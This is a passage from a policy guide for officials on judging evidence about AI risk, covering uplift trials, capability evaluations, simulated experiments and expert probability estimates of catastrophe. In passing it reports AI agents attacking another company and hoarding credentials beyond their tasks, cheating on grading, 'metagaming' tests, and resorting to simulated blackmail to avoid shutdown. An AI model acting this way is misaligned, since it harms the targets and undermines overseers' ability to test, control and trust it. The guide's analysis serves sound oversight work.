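| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet plus AI, or internet only | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87) |
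| RAND | 157 people, September 2025 to January 2026 | With or without AI | Success in cybersecurity challenges | No statistically significant benefit |

The two biology trials used models of about the same age but reached very different results. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests don't measure hands-on skill, and that novices often cannot tell when a model's answer is wrong. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The claim that AI makes novices four times better "at biology" is therefore accurate for on-screen problems but unsupported for laboratory work.

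The laboratory result doesn't show that AI was useless, either. Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core sequence, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had committed to in advance, but a lawyer who cites only one of these findings is misleading the court.

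Finishing the tasks is still a long way from causing an outbreak. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention, then produce enough of a dangerous virus and release it. The trial may understate the danger in other respects, because a real group could have more than eight weeks, more skill and a newer model. The five people who succeeded with only the internet show that the baseline for these tasks is not zero.

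Trials go out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. The study compared AI agents with people, a different design from RAND's trial. If an agent can do most of the work itself, the user's skill matters less. RAND's negative result fairly described 2025, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss the hospital claim now.

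Some comparisons are too weak to support any general claim. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of one novice using an AI tool with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. With only one participant, nobody can separate the tool's effect from that person's talent. A precise number can also come from a small sample. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold uplift for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

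The most revealing detail of an uplift trial is which tools the comparison group had. People with AI will look impressive compared with people who have no tools, but a real attacker has at least a search engine.

### Capability evaluations

A good evaluation shows that a model can do a particular task under particular conditions, so quoting the score without those conditions can mislead readers.

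Ziosi and colleagues point out that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and the tools they can use. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on what the setup let it remember. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) a model is allowed to use. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months. Over a year, the older figure implies almost a threefold increase and the newer one almost sixfold. The February estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the same models might have managed longer tasks with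 a higher limit.

A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testing was inadequate. In the computer-based biology trial, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices' results understated what the models could do. When the researchers tested the models alone on one set of problems, they scored every refusal as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what a user can get just by asking, but it gives the same score to a model that refuses to answer and a model that doesn't know the answer. The difference matters if somebody later removes the safeguards. OpenAI also found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove the July incident, and a test with an ordinary amount might never have revealed that behaviour.

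High scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests often fail to predict performance in real use, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, attributes this partly to inflated results and test conditions that differ from the real world. Hacking tests have both problems. On the test behind the July incident, OpenAI's marking would have accepted an answer that a model got by cheating, so a pass did not prove that the model had the skill being tested, though the cheating might have shown a more worrying skill. Tokenfeed's *Small models do the same cybersecurity tricks Anthropic said only Mythos could* describes an experiment in which the bug-hunting company AISLE gave eight models pieces of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. But recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier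 than finding it somewhere in an operating system, so the experiment doesn't show that small models could have done the original job.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its agents often reasoned about how the marking worked, which it calls "metagaming". This undermines tests of behaviour far more than tests of ability, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, though it could cheat or hide one it has. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, its good record in tests is weak evidence of what it will do unobserved. Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated might do things it would avoid in real life. Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's incidents includes one model that stopped when it realised its target was real, and another that realised the same thing and kept going.

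The person presenting a score should be able to say how hard the testers tried to get a different one. For a reassuring score, that means more time, better tools and attempts to get past refusals. For an alarming score, it means harder conditions and a check for cheating.

### Experiments in artificial settings

Researchers sometimes build a scenario to test whether a model will misbehave. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* describes an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The blackmail was simulated, and the researchers had designed the scenario to push the models towards it.

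Such an experiment can show that a behaviour is possible before it hurts anyone. Researchers can also change one detail at a time to learn what causes the behaviour, which is seldom possible after a real incident. But the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaves describes its behaviour in that scenario, and people often misquote it as a forecast. If a model blackmails someone in 80 percent of runs of a scenario written to elicit blackmail, the rate in an ordinary office could still be close to zero.

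It helps to ask how many scenarios the researchers tried before this one and what happened when they removed the pressure. An experiment based on a real event deserves more weight. One example is OpenAI's later test of whether models would go beyond their authorised target, because the July incident had already shown that the situation could arise.

### Theoretical argument

A theoretical argument can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. It can also mislead if a key word changes meaning partway through the argument.

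A column in TechCentral.ie argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". This gives little reassurance, as does Mueller's similar point that machines have no desires. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so either they had minds or an AI doesn't need one to carry out an attack. The column's point about dreadful security is much better, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind.

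According to an old argument in AI safety, a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to seek access and resources, because these are useful for nearly everything. For years this was only theory, but in the July incident, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The argument had predicted this kind of behaviour, which is a reason to take it more seriously. However, these agents had reduced safeguards, and many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, so their behaviour doesn't show how strong the tendency is in ordinary use, let alone in a superintelligence.

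An official should ask which assumption the argument could least afford to lose, and what people would observe if that assumption were false.

### Expert opinion without data

The same column reports that Jacob Coxon, a British engineer, left Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. This is some evidence of what people inside the company think. It is weaker evidence of the danger itself, but it has some value because insiders may have seen unpublished results.

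Expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts about it. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices would finish the core sequence without AI and 27 percent would finish with it. In fact, 6.6 percent finished without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Forecasts about extinction in the 2030s deserve at least as much caution, because the trial had a clear outcome and gave an answer within months. The trial's forecasters erred on the alarming side, but one example doesn't show that experts usually do.

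Officials should ask the expert, "What have you seen that makes you think so?" If the answer is an internal test result, a regulator may have the power to demand it, and it would be better evidence than the opinion. Saxe set a good example after the Hugging Face incident by criticising OpenAI's precautions while admitting to not knowing the details of its setup.

### When missing evidence counts

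Missing evidence counts against a claim only if a search would probably have found that evidence if the claim were true. People on both sides overlook this when they say "there is no evidence" as if that settled the matter.

The laboratory trial shows how much this matters. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI doubles a novice's odds of finishing the work, and a 50 percent chance that it makes no difference. By the researchers' own calculation, their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting doubled odds, so it would miss the effect 64 percent of the time. If AI makes no difference, the trial would find nothing about 95 percent of the time. After a negative result, the chance that AI doubles the odds is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent. The trial took eight weeks and 153 people, and its verdict of "no significant difference" should move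 the official only from 50 to 40 percent. (The actual success rates, which slightly favoured the group without AI, would lower it somewhat further.)

A larger effect would have been easier to detect. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the same null result would lower an initial 50 percent probability of an effect that large to about 22 percent. If the chance of detection had been 95 percent, the probability would have fallen to 5 percent.

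The rule also applies to incidents. On 15 July 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it knew of no attack by its models on another company, even though hundreds of its agents had been attacking one two days earlier. Its monitoring had missed the attack, so the statement would have been very weak evidence that there had been none. By contrast, if 2027 ends with no reports of AI-assisted gangs shutting down dozens of hospitals, that will be good evidence that it didn't happen, because hospitals cannot easily hide a shutdown.

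A party that bears the burden of proof can also lose a case for lack of evidence, even when nobody has looked for any. Such a judgment is not a finding that the risk is absent, and a later regulator should not cite it as one.

### Questions for any study or company report

- Which version of the model did the testers use, when, and with which safeguards switched on?
- What did the comparison group have, and is that what a real attacker would have?
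- How many people or runs were there, and did the researchers leave any out?
- Which step on the path to harm does the result concern, and what supports the other steps?
- How much time, computing power and skill went into the test? Would a determined attacker spend more?
- Did anyone read the records of the runs to look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test?
- If the effect were real, how likely was the study to detect it?
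- Who paid for the study, and could they change it? The Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers set up, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.
- What is missing from the published version? OpenAI's report on the July incident leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini noticed.
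- What result would have led the company to delay the release, and did it write that down before the test?

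## Judging probabilities of catastrophe

Evan Hubinger warns about extinction in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". An official can't judge this number without knowing how Hubinger arrived at it, which he doesn't explain in the quote.

### Where the numbers come from

People can estimate a probability by counting past cases, by modelling how the event would happen, or by relying on personal judgement. Motor insurers use the first method. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that scientists combine the first two for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but thousands of small impacts have been recorded, and scientists can extrapolate from them to estimate how rare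 large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a projection from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, which would apply only to current AI.

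Models of the mechanism exist. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (a group that studies how well people predict), lists the inputs to one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to use them. He then gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use, and a 65 percent chance that some of the power-seeking versions will do great damage, say over $1 trillion, in seeking power. Multiplying these four figures gives about 14 percent. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent.

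The 40 percent and the other inputs are Carlsmith's judgements. None of them comes from a dataset or established theory, so the result is a judgement too.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent, and warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) is about 0.3 percent. An official who wants to compare expected losses should use the ordinary average. But it would be wrong to report that the person thinks the risk is "probably about 5 percent", because the person has ruled out that figure.

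Most of the famous estimates have even less structure than this. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, according to GDN Online. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The public is more likely to hear it as a measured failure rate, like an airline's.

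### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected judgements more systematically in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which researchers question experts separately, show them the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then let them revise their own.

The team recruited its 272 experts through its own database, referrals, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team could track responses only for the database and referrals, through which it invited 826 people, 163 of whom completed the survey. The first round was in September 2025 and the other two were in October and November. In total, 214 people finished all three.

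The experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

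Without new safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8 percent for false information. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much lower than the threshold for deaths. US agencies typically value a prevented death at $10 million or more when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, so $100 billion is equivalent to at most 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's threshold.

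Financial losses can also build up over five years. In 2025 the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from online crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI accounts for only part of it. The Delphi team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

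The experts did not give separate figures for deaths and money, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5 percent concerns a million deaths. A lawyer who told a court that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI killing a million people by 2030 would misreport the study.

The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

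The Delphi results are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine out of ten experts say 1 percent and the other says 91 percent, the mean is 10 percent and the median is 1 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no track record of accurate forecasts.

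The team didn't ask about the combined chance of the 18 risks and warns readers not to infer that it is high. That chance depends on how likely the risks are to occur together. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. If they all had the same cause and always happened together, it would be 10 percent.

### Checking forecasters against events

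The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used stricter definitions. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and the rest "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on questions about politics and economics. They made their own forecasts, argued in teams, revised, and competed for prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for AI that Hadshar reports:

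| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of 0.35 percent for 2030 is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. Much of that gap probably comes from the high threshold in the first definition, a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. But the panels also had different members, and AI improved a great deal in the three years between them.

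The two groups in the tournament also disagreed with each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The disagreement was not mainly about when AGI would arrive. In a later survey of some participants, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent, and the AI experts' was 2 percent. When they assumed AGI by 2070, the medians rose to 1 and 6 percent, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

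The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

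The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.6 million from the experts.

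Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the record doesn't help an official choose between 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

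A newer forecast about AI also looks too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof ten months later. If the chance was the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years is about 6 percent a year, so such an early success would have been a surprise. One result can't show that a 60 percent forecast was wrong, and people who underestimate AI's progress in mathematics have not necessarily underestimated the danger. Still, an official should be wary of any reassurance that depends on AI improving slowly.

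### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ by factors of a hundred or more. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. For instance, a guess is not enough to justify stopping companies from publishing their models for anyone to download.

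A good track record doesn't make the guesses reliable, they say, because ordinary forecasting cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second therefore overestimates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

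They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. People also interpret the numbers in odd ways. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15 percent chance of doom as a sign of optimism.

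Critics reply that refusing to give a number still implies one. Suppose a law would be justified if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 percent. A legislator who votes against it because nobody knows the probability has acted as if it were below 1 percent, without stating a figure that others could criticise. This is a good point, but the vote shows at most that the legislator thinks the probability is below 1 percent. It may not show even that, because the legislator may believe that those who want to restrict others must prove their case, as a claimant must in court.

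Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem either. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the superforecasters, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to quantify probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but even they described what they consider the "median outcome", which is a loose statement about probability.

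A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay pointed out a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about a policy's effect on it. They also leave aside the reasons forecasters might estimate too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible rule for a legislator considering a ban, but it doesn't help an official who has to judge a developer's claim that the risk is negligible. Underestimates are also hard to detect. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred separate risks a probability of one in a million, and the true probability of each is one in a thousand, there is still a 90 percent chance that none of them will happen.

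In practice, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 0.38 and 3 percent. If a duty to report incidents were justified at any risk above 0.01 percent, and a total ban only at 10 percent or more, either estimate would justify the duty and neither would justify the ban, so the official wouldn't need to know which was right. For a measure justified only above 1 percent, the decision would depend on the estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are too unreliable to settle it. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

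### Chance and ignorance

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn calls the lower probability, one in six, "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the upper probability, four in six, "Plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. The difference between the two represents ignorance.

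Most of the difficulty in judging the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from how little is known. One expert might say 25 percent because there is strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. Another might say 25 percent with almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion. A policymaker should respond differently to the two estimates, perhaps by acting on the first and funding research in response to the second.

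Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are probably more useful than the accompanying arithmetic. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and 85 percent certain that there will be none, while for a second expert the figures are 20 and 80 percent. One standard rule for combining their answers gives a Plausibility of about 4 percent, and another gives 32 percent. Lohn accepts that such differences are a shortcoming, and that the experts' answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

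### Getting better estimates from experts

An agency that wants its own estimates should first choose and word its questions carefully. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the launch post for the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, an early version of the panel's report gave 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers complained. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, advised researchers at the Harvard conference to start from questions policymakers care about. For a regulator, "Will a novice using this model complete the laboratory work by 2028?" is a better question than "Will AI be catastrophic?"

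Each expert should then write down an estimate, a range and the reasons before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker may sway the others' estimates. Published figures can have the same effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's medians will anchor later forecasters.

After that, the experts should see one another's reasons, preferably without names, discuss them, and revise their estimates privately. Discussion can expose misread questions and missing facts, as it did among the nine specialists who estimated the effect of AI on ransomware. The experts don't have to reach agreement, and the agency should keep the first estimates so it can see who changed theirs and why.

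Combining the answers usually improves accuracy. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. Combining answers can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

The agency can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. Suppose three experts say 1, 5 and 20 percent. If their records earn them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined estimate is 6 percent. If the first and third swap weights, it is 11.7 percent. Because the weights can change the result this much, the agency should fix them before it sees the answers, and base them on accuracy on similar questions. This is feasible for forecasts of next year's test scores or cybercrime losses. It is harder for extinction, where Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving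 Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find. Equal weights are easier to defend for extinction forecasts, since accuracy in the tournament did not correlate with views on long-term risk.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

However careful the experts are, their estimate holds only if their reasoning does. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account, which they tested on reports that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth:

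P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. An expert's report contains P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The official wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe taking both possibilities into account.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

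A smaller figure in the report would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a figure that small, the same chance of error would leave the overall probability at one in a million. A court that hears such a figure should ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest looking separately for errors in an argument's theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. If each of these three parts has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, the whole argument has an 86 percent chance. If two independent arguments support the same conclusion and each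 has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

The formula applies to alarming claims too. Suppose a campaigner's argument implies a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. An official gives the argument a 20 percent chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.5 percent if it is unsound. Then P(X) is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.80, or 6.4 percent. This is far below the campaigner's figure but nearly 13 times the official's 0.5 percent, even though the official thinks the argument is probably wrong.

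The weak point is P(X|not A), which is usually another judgement. If the official put it at 10 percent, the answer would be 14 percent. METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, for example, gave a reason to lower P(A) but no figure for P(X|not A).

### Yearly and ten-year figures

Two estimates with the same percentage can describe very different risks if they cover different periods. If the chance of an event is p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A risk of 1 percent a year is 9.6 percent over a decade, and 3 percent a year is 26 percent. Multiplying the annual risk by ten gives 10 and 30 percent. This approximation is close for small risks but very inaccurate for large ones.

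The Delphi study's 10 percent covers five years. At the same yearly rate, the probability over ten years would be 19 percent, nearly double an estimate of 10 percent over a decade. The tournament experts' 3 percent for extinction by 2100 works out to about 0.04 percent a year. Ten percent over a decade is a little over 1 percent a year, more than 25 times as high.

These conversions assume that the risk is the same every year, which few people believe about AI. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about systems that improve themselves, so most of the 10 percent presumably falls in later years. An official deciding whether to act now or wait for better evidence should ask for a separate estimate for each year.

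### Questions to ask of any number

A probability of catastrophe depends on how people are expected to respond, which is easy to overlook. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a low estimate for AI may already assume the regulation that somebody is using it to oppose.

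A lawyer may not be able to test estimates of the probability of catastrophe in court, since a judge has already kept extinction probabilities out of one trial, but a regulator can ask about them by letter.

| Question | To someone who says "over 10 percent in a decade" | To someone who says "one in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the event? | Is everyone dead, or do most people survive? | Does this include disasters short of extinction? |
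| Over what period? | Which years carry most of the risk? | Is that per year, per model or per century? |
| Where does the figure come from? | Which steps did you estimate separately? | What data or model could support so small a number? |
| What response does it assume? | How far would new safeguards lower it? | Which safeguards does it rely on, and could they fail? |
| How wide is the range? | What is the lowest figure you would call reasonable? | What is the highest? |
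| What if the argument is wrong? | How large would the risk be then? | How likely is a serious flaw? |
| Who else did you ask? | Is this a mean, and what was the median? | Did people who think the risk is high take part? |
| What is your record? | Which of your past warnings came true? | Did you foresee how fast AI would improve? |
| What would change your mind? | What could happen next year that would halve it? | What could happen next year that would raise it tenfold? |

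## Inflated claims and their effect on regulators' attention

In 2026, OpenAI asked a court to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, from its litigation with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as speculative and alarmist. In 2023, Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

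The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can believe that a danger deserves the world's attention and still think one witness's opinion about it is too speculative for a trial. But it is hard to reconcile the word "alarmist" with Altman's signature. The simplest explanation is that Altman was addressing governments and the public, while the lawyers were trying to win a case. The charge of double standards came from the Midas Project, a campaign group with its own grievance, since OpenAI had earlier served it with a sweeping subpoena. Neither the apparent double standard nor the critics' grievance helps an official decide whether Russell is right.

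### What developers gain

A developer that makes its technology sound very powerful can attract investors, customers and staff. In a column on the warnings of September 2026, GZERO Media pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge sums on data centres. The column also suggested that companies struggling to finance and build data centres have a reason to want the whole industry to slow down.

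Frightening claims can also work as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very capable. The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to stand out as the safety-conscious developer.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which tends to end in disappointment within a few years, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation but gives no date. Without a date, nobody can show that the promise has failed, and a company can reinterpret a vague promise when its plans change. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these promises also make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful guardians of the technology. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains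 how such promises might influence regulators but does not measure whether they did.

Developers can also gain from playing danger down. Doing so may bring them fewer rules, lower insurance costs, calmer customers and less local opposition to their data centres. Jacob Coxon, the British engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private (quoted in Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

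One company can have both motives. It may want investors to believe that its next model will do most office work, and regulators to believe that the same model needs no new rules. Officials should therefore compare what a company tells each audience about the same system. Others who make claims about AI risk have interests too. Campaigners raise money from worried people, and politicians who have promised to win a technological race don't want to hear that the race is dangerous.

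### How much a motive should count

An official can allow for a speaker's motive by comparing how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities determines how much the statement should change the official's mind.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's new model can break into hospital networks unaided, and the company announces that it can. If the company would make this claim in 90 percent of cases where it was true and 60 percent of cases where it was false, the official's estimate should rise to only about 14 percent. If the company would make the claim whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. A motive to make the claim can make it worthless as evidence, but the estimate should fall only if the company is more likely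 to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

Now suppose the company sells the model to hospitals as safe, so the same statement would hurt its business. It might admit the problem in 30 percent of cases where it was real and 3 percent of cases where it was not, perhaps after a faulty test. An admission would then raise the official's estimate from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Silence would lower it only to about 7 percent, because the company would usually keep quiet even if the problem were real. These percentages are invented, but an official who writes down rough estimates will at least notice when a statement carries almost no information.

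American evidence law follows similar reasoning. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, but they admit it when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

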